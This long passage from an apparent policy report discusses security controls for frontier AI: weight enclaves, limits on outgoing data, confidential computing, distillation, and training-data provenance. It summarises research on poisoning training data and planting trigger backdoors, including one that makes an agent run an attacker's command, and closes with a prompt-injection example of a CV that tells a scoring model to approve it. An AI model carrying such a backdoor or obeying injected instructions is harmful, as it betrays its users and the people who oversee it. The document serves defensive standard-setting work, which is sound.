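The draft is an overlay on SP 800-53. It reproduces about 40 controls and enhancements, fills in some of their blanks and adds guidance. For example, control IA-3 requires an organization to identify and authenticate "organization-defined devices" before they connect. The draft fills in that blank with the AI accelerators (specialized chips) that handle the most sensitive models. The Task Force has filled in more blanks than NIST did in its outline for predictive AI.

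The central idea is to place one isolated area inside another. The outer area, the SL5 Network, has no connection to any outside network. Researchers can write code and run experiments there fairly freely. Inside it are "weight enclaves", which hold the protected models and the machines that train, run or study them. Each enclave must be in a single building and can run only tested, cryptographically signed code. Nobody may program interactively inside an enclave.

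Suppose a researcher wants to know why a model gives a certain answer. The researcher writes an analysis program in the outer network, has it tested and signed, and sends it into the enclave. The program examines the weights there and sends back a short result. This takes longer than typing commands and watching the response, but the researcher never handles the weights.

Hardware limits how much data can leave an enclave. Any data above the limit has to travel on encrypted physical media, which would make it very hard to train one model across several sites. Thiergart and colleagues suggest, as a speculative example, that some kinds of training could work with updates carried between buildings on drives once a day.

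Staff vetting also has five levels, which depend on how much access a job requires. Everyone fills in a long background questionnaire modeled on the US government's form for security clearances. The highest levels add closer monitoring and interviews with the employee and people who know them. Only people cleared at the highest level may enter the protected areas unescorted, and at least two must be present at all times. Operations on the weights need approval from two people, under SP 800-53's enhancement for dual authorization.

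Some of these controls are easy to audit. An auditor can check that every entrance has two interlocking doors, or that connections between buildings pass through two encryption devices from different manufacturers. Other controls aren't ready. Thiergart and colleagues list many unresolved questions, including these:

- How much data should be able to leave an enclave?
- Can a private company vet people well enough to find a foreign agent, or does it need the government's help?
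- Can any long-distance connection resist a state, even with several encryption devices?
- Will chips with the required protections be available in time?
- Does an enclave need its own rack, its own room or its own building?
- How can a company screen foreign staff to the same standard, or monitor employees in states with strict privacy laws, such as California and Illinois?
- Does it mean anything for a company's own security chief to certify its buildings?

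They also admit that no existing method reliably finds hostile content in incoming training data. A company could not yet comply with the draft in full, because some requirements have no agreed content. But the list is useful to anyone writing a baseline, because it identifies which requirements need research before a committee can specify them.

Drafters can also consult two texts on the ordinary parts of the problem. NIST's *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026), a July draft, compares threats to AI data centers with existing protections and gives basic recommendations. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) examines gaps in current standards for the buildings where companies train frontier models, on the assumption that states and insiders will attack them.

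### How long a model takes to leave

A limit on outgoing data can stop a theft that nobody has noticed. A 1-terabyte model is 8 trillion bits, so copying it out at 1 megabit (a million bits) per second takes 8 million seconds, or about 93 days. If the company also runs a public service that sends customers a million tokens (pieces of words) per second, at 4 bytes each, that service sends 4 million bytes per second. At that rate, it sends as much data as the whole model contains in 250,000 seconds, or just under three days.

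The danger is that an intruder could take control of the machines running the service and make them send pieces of the weights along with the answers. Customers can't get the weights just by asking for them.

RAND recommends basing a limit on the assumption that a model's "effective" size is at most a tenth of its actual size, for two reasons. A model often still works decently when each number is cut to 4 bits, which would halve the example to 500 gigabytes. In some designs, part of the model might also be dangerous on its own. The last column below is based on that assumption.

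| Outgoing channel | Kilobits per second | Time for the full 1 terabyte | Time for 100 gigabytes |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND's SL4 example, 5% of the weights per year | 13 | 20 years | 2 years |
| RAND's SL5 example, 50 gigabytes per month | 152 | 20 months | 2 months |
| Research network at 1 megabit per second | 1,000 | 93 days | 9 days |
| Spare capacity of the public service, if its limit is 10% above normal traffic | 3,200 | 29 days | 3 days |
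| All normal output of the public service | 32,000 | Under 3 days | 7 hours |

The SL5 example allows more data out than the SL4 one because its 50 gigabytes also cover drives and documents that several people have approved. SL5 keeps the SL4 limit on network connections. A fixed limit in gigabytes protects a large model much better than a small one, so a baseline should state the limit as a share of the model's effective size.

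A limit of 1 megabit per second is slow for a research network but still too fast to protect model weights. An intruder could take out an effective copy in nine days, and RAND notes that most advanced intruders remain undiscovered for years. Under the 5% rule, taking out the same copy would require two years, by which time it would be worth less to a thief. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that the computing power needed to reach a given performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, after two years a competitor could match the stolen model with about an eighth of the original computing power.

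Researchers could probably work under the 5% rule with some effort. Together they could export about 137 megabytes a day, which is enough for text, measurements and charts but not for a full record of what happens inside a model. Thiergart and colleagues suggest keeping data-heavy tools inside the enclave and exporting only summaries. The limit doesn't apply to incoming data, so researchers can send in as much code as they need.

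The same rule would make a public service unworkable. It would allow about 400 tokens per second for all customers together (5% of 1 terabyte per year), and the example service sends 2,500 times as many. If the company instead sets the limit 10% above normal traffic, an intruder could use the spare capacity to send out the whole model in 29 days without displacing any customer's answers. A limit can't be the main defense, but it is still worth having because it blocks the fastest thefts.

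A company that offers its model to the public therefore needs to ensure that the machines holding the weights can send out only answers. RAND's SL4 measures include a simple, specialized device at the boundary that can pass requests to the model but can't run arbitrary code. At SL3, RAND also recommends alerts for large amounts of output that a person couldn't read, because pieces of the weights would look like that unless the thief disguised them.

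The experts RAND consulted disagreed heatedly about output limits. Some considered them extremely useful and compatible with normal work, and others thought them ineffective and very harmful to legitimate use. The calculation suggests that the first view is right for research networks and the second for public services, so a baseline that set one limit for both would be either useless or impossible to follow.

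Output limits also depend on dangerous models staying large. Under a limit that makes stealing a 1-terabyte model take 20 years, stealing a 10-gigabyte model would take about 73 days. RAND accepts that the approach might fail if a model that small became dangerous enough to protect.

But isolation doesn't have to be perfect. *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, applies similar arithmetic to small hidden leaks. At 5 kilobits per second, copying a model with 70 billion one-byte parameters takes over three years. A company can therefore tolerate some slow leaks and spend its money on closing the fast ones.

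### Protecting weights while a chip uses them

Confidential computing protects data while it is being used by keeping it in a part of the hardware that the rest of the computer can't read. For a model, it should work roughly as follows. The chip first proves what it is and which code it is running. The weights arrive encrypted, and the chip decrypts them only in its protected memory. Approved code runs the model and releases the answer. An intruder who controls the surrounding computer sees only encrypted weights.

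RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing was an important next step, though it wasn't ready for production use in mid-2024. RAND sets three conditions for using it on weights. The hardware must resist physical attacks, the decryption key must never leave the protected area, and only audited, signed code may run there. That code must output only the model's response, because otherwise an intruder could use it to extract the weights.

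Pattern Labs (now Irregular) and Anthropic have published a design paper on using confidential computing to protect both customers' data and the model. Irregular says in its announcement that the paper goes further than RAND's brief directions. Irregular's chief executive also co-authored RAND's report, so the two recommendations of confidential computing aren't fully independent. The broad agreement among RAND's other experts is stronger evidence.

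Current chips don't yet meet the SL5 draft's requirements. Thiergart and colleagues want the accelerator itself to block the surrounding computer from accessing its memory, but on Nvidia's Blackwell chips that protection depends partly on the computer's main processor. The manufacturers' security claims also don't cover physical attacks. Even when code is signed, an intruder might run several approved operations in an unusual order and leak data that none of them would leak alone. The draft suggests having the chip check the order, or combining operations into larger units that someone has verified as a whole.

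Most companies can't build these features themselves, but they can test what they buy. The draft calls for buyers to check a sample of accelerators before accepting delivery by trying to read protected memory from the host computer, checking each chip's proof of identity, and trying to load unsigned code. An ordinary auditor could repeat all three tests.

A highly secure service for users now looks more feasible than it did in 2024, when RAND wrote that SL5 was "currently not possible". RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) concludes that a company could now use proven technology to build SL5 data centers for running finished models. These would use strict internal partitions and data diodes, which let data through in only one direction. They would have fixed software, limited connections and restricted physical access, so RAND recommends them for national security, emergency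 response and pilot projects. A popular chatbot would need more connections and more frequent changes than such a data center allows.

The table below gives examples of weight controls that a drafter could write now. The first three suit any company that stores valuable weights, and the last two are mainly for companies that train leading models.

| Draft control | How an auditor could test it | Residual risk |
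|---|---|---|
| Register every full copy of the weights and keep copies only on listed servers | Search other storage for matching files | A copy in a disguised format |
| Let staff use the weights only through tools that can't return them | Try to read the raw weights from a researcher's account | A flaw in one of the tools |
| Require two people to approve each new copy | Ask one administrator to make a copy alone | Two people who cooperate |
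| Limit outgoing data in hardware, as a share of the model's effective size | Send test data at full speed and measure how much gets out | Very slow theft, or a small model |
| Load weights only on chips that accept nothing but signed code | Try to run unsigned code | Physical attacks, or a flaw in signed code |

### What developers promise

Leading developers describe their weight security in frontier safety frameworks, which are company policies for managing catastrophic risks. In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) count 12 companies that published or updated such frameworks in 2025. Companies typically say in these policies that they will apply certain protections once a model reaches a certain capability. RAND found in 2024 that early versions often named the attackers a model should be safe from but had no concrete plans for security measures.

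Outside reviewers still found the promises vague a year later. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. The median was 21% on risk treatment, the part that includes protection against model theft. A company that adopted the best practices found across the 12 would have scored 54% on that part, so companies could already have made much better promises.

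These scores cover much more than weights. A low score also doesn't prove that a company's weights are easy to steal, because Stelling and colleagues assessed what companies wrote rather than what they did. A company might also describe its security measures vaguely to avoid helping attackers. That is a fair reason not to publish a server room's layout, but it doesn't explain why a company can't say which class of attacker it defends against or whether researchers can read the full weights.

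The wording of a company's promise determines whether anyone can tell that the company has broken it. Stelling and colleagues found that companies often wrote that they "may consider" an action or would take it "as appropriate", and tended to promise to develop protections later. Some revisions weakened earlier commitments without a clear explanation. California law allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own framework, but what counts as a violation remains unclear. Under such a law, a company that makes precise promises takes on more legal risk than one that makes vague ones. A shared baseline would reduce this disadvantage, because every company would have to meet the same minimum and outside auditors could check whether it did.

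### Copying a model through its answers

Someone can copy much of what a model does without access to its weights. In distillation, a developer asks a model many questions and trains another model on the answers. The new model has different weights but learns to behave like the original on the kinds of questions asked. A billion tokens of answers, for example, take up only 4 gigabytes, and the public service described above sends out that much in about 17 minutes.

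Encryption, enclaves and protected chips don't prevent distillation, because it uses the answers the company sells. An output limit low enough to prevent it would end the service. RAND includes distillation among its 38 routes of attack but treats the defenses against it as less reliable than most of its other defenses. At SL3, a company limits how fast each account can use the model, looks for patterns that suggest distillation, and blocks the accounts responsible. It also has to look for patterns across accounts, because an attacker can open many. At SL4, the company slightly alters the outputs, for example by adding small errors to the probabilities that some services report for each token.

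All of these measures can affect honest customers. A customer testing a chatbot on a million past support questions may look like one that is copying the model. Altering the probabilities makes the service a little worse for anyone who needs accurate ones. An auditor can check that a developer looks for distillation, and can run a test attack, but no one has set a standard for how much copying the developer must catch. A baseline should treat distillation as a separate threat with its own residual risk, so that a developer can't claim to have prevented copying just because it has secured the weights file.

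Thiergart and colleagues count a model's outputs among the assets that need protection at SL5, partly because of distillation. Their network has no public users, which removes most of that risk. To save bandwidth, they suggest removing the model's intermediate reasoning from responses leaving the enclave. This would also give anyone trying to copy the model less to learn from.

### When the weights are public

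Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download. RAND excludes such models from its security levels because securing one copy achieves nothing once others are freely available. Limits on outgoing data, restrictions on who can read the weights and tools that prevent copying no longer serve a purpose. Looking for distillation is also pointless, since anyone who wants to copy the model can download the original. The developer can't undo publication because it can't recall copies others have saved.

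The controls that protect secrecy still matter before a developer publishes its weights. The developer may want to finish its safety tests before anyone else has the weights, and an early theft would make that impossible. RAND cites press reports of leaks involving models from Meta and Mistral, and describes at least one of them as the irreversible leak of one of the most capable models of its time.

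Integrity controls matter at least as much after publication as before. An attacker could put an altered version of the model on a download site, so the developer should sign the official file and protect the account that publishes it. A company that downloads the model should check the signature and store an approved copy. Confidential computing is still useful after publication, but for protecting the user's data instead of the model.

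Weights that a company has fine-tuned on private documents still need the full set of secrecy controls, even though anyone can download the original model. A baseline should therefore apply to each version of the weights separately. Otherwise, a company could classify a model trained on its salary records as open and leave it unprotected.

### What it costs research

The lower levels, SL1 and SL2, cost relatively little. Many organizations already have most of these measures, which are good practice for any company with valuable data. RAND estimates that SL3 needs a security team of at least two dozen people or 5% of staff, whichever is larger, and that SL4 needs about 100 people. At SL4, changes to the software that handles the weights also wait at least 24 hours so that several people can check them for anything malicious. This delay would slow researchers who normally test several changes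 a day.

At SL5, security takes priority over keeping the system running. An engineer couldn't connect an outside device to the isolated network, even to fix an urgent fault, and training across several sites might become impossible. Supporters of strict security reply that a competitor or a hostile state could gain years of expensive work from a stolen model. Skeptics can reply that the controls hinder the company's work every day, though such an attack may never come, and that a developer who slows down alone may lose its lead to one who doesn't. Staff may also get around controls that make their work too hard, for instance by keeping an unofficial copy of the weights somewhere convenient.

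Thiergart and colleagues try to reduce the burden by applying the strictest rules only to models that pass a capability threshold. Those models have to be in an enclave, while researchers can experiment quickly in the outer network. But each company sets its own threshold, so a company in a hurry could set it just above its current model's capabilities. A baseline would need to define the threshold itself or require someone outside the company to approve it.

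RAND generally advises companies to carry out one level properly before spending heavily on the next, except for measures that take years. Chip protections are the clearest example, because the manufacturer must include them before finalizing the design. A company that may need SL5 in 2029 could spend 2027 removing stray copies and restricting who can read the weights while it negotiates with chipmakers and plans its buildings. It could also record how much data its researchers export each week, which would give the Task Force some of the evidence it needs to set a limit.

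## Writing controls for training pipelines and data provenance

A company can guard its finished weights perfectly and still release a compromised model, because someone may have tampered with the data or the training earlier. Isolating the training machines, as the SL5 draft proposes, doesn't protect against poisoned text that the company collects from the web.

Some controls for the training pipeline stop people from changing data and code without permission, much like the controls for weights. Others establish data provenance, a record of where data came from, who changed it and how. The six existing controls that MITRE's SAFE-AI lists for data poisoning don't include such a record, so anyone drafting controls has to look elsewhere for it.

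### From a web page to a released model

The table follows the data for a chatbot through five steps.

| Step | What an attacker could alter | Record that could reveal it | What the record would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collection | Web pages before the company downloads them, or the stored copies afterwards | Address, time and hash of each document | Text that was malicious when it arrived |
| Filtering | The filter, or the data that comes out of it | Signed version of the filter, and a log of every removal and change | Poison that a working filter doesn't recognize |
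| Training | Code, settings, the order of the data, or a saved copy of the model | Hashes of the data and code used, and signed copies of the model at intervals | Changes between two saved copies |
| Fine-tuning | Examples from contractors, users or other models | Who or what wrote each example, and who approved it | A dishonest contributor whom the company trusts |
| Release | The weights, or the smaller files that come with them | Signed list of every file | Anything already wrong with the approved model |

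Stored data is the easiest part to protect. Banerjee and Aarne recommend storing data so that it can't be changed once written, and having several people approve any new version of a dataset. *Sentry* (2025), a paper on authenticating datasets and models, adds that companies need to check integrity at every step, since an attack can happen at any point.

Filtering is easier to overlook. An attacker who swaps the company's filter for a weaker one can get poisoned text through without altering the data. Banerjee and Aarne suggest planting samples that the filter should catch. If they get through, someone may have tampered with the filter. An auditor could run this test with samples the company has never seen.

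During training, the weights change with every update, so there is no approved file to compare them with. Banerjee and Aarne consider recording the weights before and after each update, along with the data and settings used, but they expect this to take too much storage. If a 1-terabyte model went through 100,000 updates, one copy per update would fill 100,000 terabytes. A baseline could instead require signed copies of the weights at intervals and a hash of each batch of data, which takes up almost no space.

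Fine-tuning uses much less data than pretraining, and most of it comes from private sources, so an attacker usually needs an insider. Banerjee and Aarne suspect that companies therefore check this data less carefully. Banerjee and Aarne also want a record of which model wrote each synthetic example. A model can pass on a hidden trait to another model through examples that look unrelated to the trait, if both models started from the same base model.

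### What each kind of record proves

A hash is a short code calculated from a file's contents. Changing one character of the file produces a different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash. A digital signature shows who approved a file. The signer creates it with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the holder of the private key signed exactly those contents.

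A build attestation is a signed statement of how someone produced a file. Many use the in-toto format, which *Agentic process evidence* (2026) describes as signed records that let a user check whether the expected steps took place. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a scheme for grading such evidence. According to *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026), a SLSA attestation identifies the system that built the software, the build instructions and settings, and the hashes of the components used.

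With ordinary software, an outsider can often use this information to repeat the build and compare the result. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) reports that over 96% of the packages in one version of Debian, a free operating system, come out identical in such tests. Training runs rarely produce identical results when repeated, so an auditor has to trust the machine that wrote the attestation.

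Model signing applies signatures to all the files a model needs. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) has a format that lists the hash of each file, including weights, settings and datasets, and puts one signature on the whole list. Nvidia uses this format for every model version in its catalogue. With the tool announced in Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML*, a publisher can sign a model with one command and a user can check it with another. OpenSSF's *Signing the Future* (2026) describes work to extend the format to datasets and agents' workflows.

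Publishers often sign only some of a model's files. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attack that uses the unsigned ones, such as the templates that format a user's message for the model. Signing every file and checking the signatures whenever the model runs would prevent that attack, so a baseline should require both. An auditor could test this by changing one line of a template and seeing whether the model still loads.

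An AI bill of materials lists a model's datasets, software libraries and any earlier models it came from. The two main formats are SPDX and CycloneDX. If a dataset turns out to be poisoned, a company can search these lists for every product that used it. But the list doesn't record how the components were combined, and nothing in it proves that it is accurate. In an Internet-Draft (a proposal that anyone may submit to the body that writes internet standards), Sharif criticizes both formats for lacking cryptographic verification. Someone writing a control can fix part of this by requiring a hash beside each component's name.

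### A signed manifest, worked through

Suppose a company fine-tunes a customer service assistant on three files. On March 10, an engineer lists them in a manifest and signs it. (These hashes are invented and shortened. A real one usually has 64 characters.)

| File | Source | Collected | Hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support tickets | The company's help desk | March 2 | 7c1e…09a4 |
| Product manuals | The company's website | March 3 | 19fb…e2d0 |
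| Forum answers | A public forum | March 5 | e52a…713b |

On March 20, just before training, a program recalculates the three hashes and checks the signature. The result depends on what has happened in the meantime:

- An intruder edited the support tickets on March 12. The hash no longer matches, and the program stops the training.
- The intruder also put the new hash in the manifest. Now the hashes match, but the signature fails because the intruder doesn't have the engineer's private key.
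- The intruder stole the key, or the engineer is the attacker. Both checks pass. Requiring a second employee's signature would make this harder.
- A stranger posted 300 malicious answers on the forum on March 1. Both checks pass, because the file is exactly what the engineer signed.

In the last case, the hash proves that nobody has changed the file since March 10, but it doesn't show whether the file was clean on that date. The manifest also makes the poisoned data harder to remove, because the program would reject a cleaned version until someone signed it.

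Data can also be altered between collection and signing. If an intruder edited the tickets on March 6, the altered tickets would also pass both checks. A baseline can close this gap by requiring a signature as soon as data arrives, and an auditor can compare the collection and signing dates.

### How little poisoned text is enough

Researchers showed in 2023 that poisoning web data was cheap. NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025), joint guidance from security agencies in the United States, Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, summarizes two of their methods. Some datasets are lists of web addresses, so an attacker can buy expired domains on the list and change their content. Buying enough domains to poison a dataset often cost about $1,000, and sometimes as little as $60. The other method is to edit Wikipedia shortly before it publishes a regular copy of itself. The researchers estimated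 that an attacker could poison up to 6.5% of Wikipedia this way.

It was less clear how much poisoned data an attacker would need to compromise a large model. Earlier experiments had assumed that the attacker controls a fixed percentage of the training data, which for a large model would be an enormous amount of text. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. The researchers, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, produced the 250-document figure that Banerjee and Aarne cite.

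Souly and colleagues trained 72 models from scratch, in four sizes from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data to teach the models to produce gibberish whenever a trigger phrase appeared. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models had over 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest models' training text.

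The researchers also found that in fine-tuning, the number of poisoned examples mattered far more than their share. Increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the attack's success.

Gibberish is a simple behavior to plant, and nobody has shown that 250 documents would be enough for a more complicated behavior or a much larger model. Souly and colleagues also didn't test whether the backdoor would survive post-training, the later stages that turn a raw model into a usable assistant. Further training on clean text slowly weakened a similar backdoor in one of their other experiments.

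Studies from 2026 have tested post-training, with mixed results. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) poisoned 0.1% of the initial training data for models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, then turned each model into an agent using only clean data. The backdoor made the agent run an attacker's command when it encountered a trigger. Each agent had 32 attempts at each of about 1,000 test requests, and the attack counted as successful on a request if any attempt ran the command. The more effective of two kinds of trigger worked on 13% of requests for the smallest model, 52% for the middle one and 93% for the largest. The other worked on only about 10% of requests even for the largest model.

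That attack used far more than 250 poisoned documents. At 0.0005% of the data, or 2,500 documents, the less effective trigger worked on 1.4% of requests, and that figure comes from a single training run. So a baseline shouldn't treat 250 documents as a universal threshold. But an agent that runs an attacker's command on even 1% of triggered requests is dangerous if many people use it.

Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, found a more reassuring result about model size. They poisoned models of 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters to favor one company over its competitor. After fine-tuning on clean data, the smallest model kept about 40% of the effect and a 709-million-parameter model kept under 15%. One possible reason this differs from the earlier result is that ordinary fine-tuning can overwrite a preference but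 may not affect a behavior that appears only with a trigger.

Backdoors planted during fine-tuning may be more fragile. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), poisoning 90 of the 4,500 examples (2%) that taught a model to refuse harmful requests produced a backdoor that worked over 90% of the time. A later round of clean training switched it off, but the equivalent round had almost no effect on the backdoor in Hu and colleagues' experiment. Developers can't yet predict whether later training will remove poison.

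Graf and colleagues also estimated how much planted text would reach a training set. They simulated adding comments to pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. About 3.4% of pages had comment sections, 72% of the planted comments survived when software extracted the text, and 5.5% of those got through standard filters. Together, these rates imply that planted comments would reach the training set from 0.13% of pages, which is about twice Wikipedia's share of the documents in one recent training set. Moderators who delete spam would lower that share. Planted advertisements never reached the extracted text.

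Better filters would offer limited protection. If 250 poisoned documents are enough and a filter catches 99.9% of those planted, the attacker has to plant 250,000. Banerjee and Aarne calculate that this would be only 0.00029% of the text for a hypothetical model trained on 100 trillion tokens. The filter would also discard some clean text by mistake. If it discarded 1%, the company would lose a trillion tokens.

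### Could an auditor check what the guidance asks for?

NIST's main text on this subject is *Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models* (SP 800-218A; Booth, Souppaya and colleagues, 2024). It adapts NIST's general advice on secure software to the development of AI models, and NIST plans to use it in the control overlay for AI developers. It rates tasks as high, medium or low priority but describes itself as "not a checklist to follow".

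Some of its tasks are still easy to check. Developers should publish hashes or signatures for their models, and an auditor can confirm that they match. Developers should also track where their data came from "when known" and document which data has no known origin, and an auditor can ask for that document. But Booth and colleagues set no limit on how much data can be of unknown origin, so a company that listed 90% of its data that way would have completed the task.

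Other tasks are harder to audit. Booth and colleagues give high priority to analyzing data for signs of poisoning and scanning every model for backdoors. An auditor could verify that a scan took place, but not that it would have found a backdoor. They also note that reviewing old training data can help find the cause of a problem, yet they only ask developers to "consider" keeping it. A baseline should require developers to keep it for at least as long as the model is in use.

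NSA and its partners wrote mainly for organizations that use AI systems, and their ten general practices include hashes, encryption, access controls and a signed record of data changes that nobody can edit afterwards. Their most useful recommendations are specific enough to test. A company that downloads a dataset should compare each item with the hash its publisher recorded and discard anything that has changed. This would defeat an attacker who buys an expired domain and replaces the data hosted there. Before each training run, the company should also verify the database's certificate and abort the run if the check fails. An auditor could alter one record in a test copy and see whether the change is detected.

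This doesn't work for pages a company collects from the web itself, because there is no original version to compare them with. NSA suggests trusting only information that appears on many different websites. That would stop an attacker with one domain, but an attacker who can post comments across thousands of sites could fake that agreement. NSA also advises organizations that can't check web data properly to avoid it for now, but few developers of large language models could do so.

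Two other NSA recommendations look weak after the 2025 and 2026 experiments. NSA suggests adding clean data so that the model "forgets" a small number of poisoned examples, but Souly and colleagues found that extra clean data mixed in during training made little difference. NSA also treats sudden changes in a model's behavior as a sign of attack, but a backdoor doesn't change the model's behavior until someone uses the trigger.

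NSA also encourages customers to demand a certificate that a dataset or model is free of "known" compromised data, but a supplier that never checked could truthfully sign one because it would know of no compromised data. A better certificate would state what the supplier checked, which tests it used and what share of the data those tests covered.

Data provenance standards mostly specify how to record origins and leave others to decide which origins are acceptable. Content credentials, for instance, add signed information to a photograph's file about its source and edits, but the NSA points out that they don't show whether the content is true. Sharif's draft would go further and connect signed records from the training data to the model's answers. But it is one person's proposal, and *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) reports that there is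 no efficient way yet to cryptographically tie a record of the data to the resulting model. A dishonest company could sign a clean dataset and a poisoned model, and an auditor would have trouble proving that the model wasn't trained on that dataset.

Of these texts, only Banerjee and Aarne's proposal for integrity standards focuses mainly on backdoors and secret loyalties. A model with a secret loyalty would work for an attacker in many situations without a trigger. They think current models can't do this but future ones may be able to. They want NIST to develop voluntary standards with three levels, which would add integrity protections to RAND's SL3, SL4 and SL5. The first level is meant to defend against about ten attackers with up to $1 million, the second against about 100 attackers with a year and up to $10 million, and the third against the same attackers as the SL5 draft.

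Banerjee and Aarne leave NIST to decide which measures belong in each level, so an auditor couldn't use the levels yet. An auditor could check many of the measures they discuss, such as signed copies of the model, logs of every change to the data, and approval by several people before a model goes into use.

RAND's scale also suits theft better than poisoning. Stealing well-protected weights takes money and skill, so it makes sense to add defenses as attackers get stronger. But a teenager and an intelligence agency can both post text on a public website, and the person who poisoned DeepSeek's training data worked alone. Controls on public data therefore belong at the lowest level of any baseline, below where Banerjee and Aarne's scale begins.

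### Why nobody can certify a model as clean

There is no reliable test for a hidden backdoor. A tester who sees only the model's answers has to guess the trigger. Hu and colleagues' poisoned models scored within one point of the clean ones on general benchmarks and never ran the attacker's command on a standard set of ordinary tasks. Banerjee and Aarne think examining the weights works better, though attackers can design backdoors to evade this. Searching the data for poison can also fail. Banerjee and Aarne cite an attack on fine-tuning data in which a language model couldn't pick out the poisoned examples even after researchers told it exactly how the attack worked.

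People can't read all the data either. A person who read 20,000 tokens an hour for 2,000 hours a year would need 6,500 years to read the 260 billion tokens that Souly and colleagues used for their largest models. Checking a random sample would probably miss the poisoned documents. If those tokens were in documents of about 1,000 tokens each, a sample of 10,000 documents would have about a 1% chance of including any of the 250 poisoned ones. Random samples are still useful for checking whether the provenance records are accurate, because errors in those records are likely to be more common than poisoned documents.

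Many companies also start from a model that someone else trained. Booth and colleagues suggest considering this because it saves work, but the company can't see the model's history. That history is even harder to trace when a third party compresses the model to run on smaller computers. Liu and Tsai examined 198 of the most downloaded collections of compressed models and found that none recorded everything an outsider would need to rebuild the files and compare them. The original developer's signature doesn't cover the compressed copy, and a signature from the third party shows only who compressed it.

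This problem is fairly easy to solve. When Liu and Tsai supplied two missing details, a compiler setting and the exact recipe for compressing each part of the model, they reproduced seven of eight test files exactly. A baseline could require publishers to record those details, and an auditor could check them by repeating the compression. Even a perfect match would not show whether the original model was clean.

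Even developers who know their data sources have reasons to keep them secret. A list of sources could help a competitor copy a successful mix of data, reveal confidential purchases, or give copyright holders evidence for a lawsuit. Banerjee and Aarne also want companies to keep their data filters secret, because an attacker who understands a filter can write text that gets past it. Booth and colleagues only ask developers to consider disclosing where their data came from.

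A developer could keep its full manifest secret from the public and still show it to an auditor. On the day training starts, it could publish only the manifest's hash, which wouldn't reveal the sources. If an auditor or a court later asked for the manifest, they could check it against the hash to detect any edits. Lawsuits would remain a worry, though, and some companies might prefer not to keep a manifest because it could end up as evidence.

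### What an incomplete record is still good for

The best reason to keep provenance records is that even a partial record narrows the search for the cause after something goes wrong. The records often have gaps, and they can't show that data is clean.

Suppose the forum's moderators discover the 300 malicious answers in June and tell the company. The manifest shows that the forum file was used to train the assistant, so the company knows which model to withdraw. If the company also recorded the address and date of each answer, it can find the 300, remove them and retrain the model from an earlier copy. It doesn't need a complete record of its other data to do this. Without any record, it might not know that it had used the forum.

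The search is harder when the company notices strange behavior first and doesn't know the cause. For example, version 5 of a model might have a backdoor that testers can't trigger in version 4. The records show that version 5 used 40 datasets, and matching hashes show that 34 of them haven't changed since version 4. Investigators can start with the other six, but they should also check the 34 unchanged datasets. Version 5 may be larger than version 4, and Hu and colleagues' backdoor worked better in larger models, so the same poison could have been in version 4 with too little effect for anyone to notice.

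Someone still has to discover the attack, and a backdoor that nobody triggers could stay hidden for years. Retraining a large model after the discovery may cost millions, so Booth and colleagues recommend deciding in advance when to stop using a model and return to an earlier version. The record also shows which earlier version predates the bad data.

A drafter could write the following controls now.

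| Draft control | How an auditor could test it | Residual risk |
|---|---|---|
| Record the source, date and hash of all training data on arrival, and report the share with no known source | Trace a random sample back to its sources | Data that was malicious on arrival |
| Check a signed manifest before every training run | Change one file in a test copy and try to start a run | A stolen key, or an insider who can sign |
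| Log every filter and change applied to the data | Repeat one step and compare the result | Poison that the filter doesn't recognize |
| Test filters with planted samples | Plant new samples | Types of poison that nobody has thought to test |
| Sign every file in a release, and record how to reproduce compressed copies | Alter a template, and repeat one compression | A backdoor in the original model |
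| Keep the training data, or a way to recover it, while the model is in use | Ask for a document from a past training run | An attack that nobody discovers |

A company that fine-tunes a model on its own documents could manage most of these controls with a spreadsheet and an open-source signing tool. For a developer that trains on trillions of tokens from the web, the first control is the hardest, because the records would have to cover hundreds of millions of pages or more. The developer could automatically record each page's address, date and hash when downloading it. Older collections and purchased datasets may lack this information, so the first report would probably list a large share of the data as being of unknown origin. The developer could reduce that share as it replaced those datasets.

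## Writing controls for models and agents in use

A running model takes in text that nobody at the company wrote or approved, and an agent may act on that text within seconds.

### Why input checking doesn't carry over

Ordinary programs protect themselves by checking what people type into them. A form that asks for a year of birth can reject anything except four digits. An email agent can't use a rule like that, because a genuine email can contain almost any text, including requests. "Please send me the March invoice" is an instruction from an outsider, and the agent's user may well want the agent to follow it.

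Databases once had a problem that looks similar, called SQL injection. An attacker types a database command into a box meant for something harmless, such as a surname, and a badly written program passes the command to the database, which runs it. Programmers prevent this with parameterized queries, which fix the command in advance and send the surname separately, so the database treats the surname as data whatever it contains.

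In December 2025, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, in which technical director David C explains why this remedy doesn't work for language models. A model only predicts the next token from all the text so far, so nothing inside it enforces a boundary between the company's instructions and a stranger's email. In his example, a recruiter's tool scores job applications, and one applicant hides a sentence in a CV telling the model to approve it.

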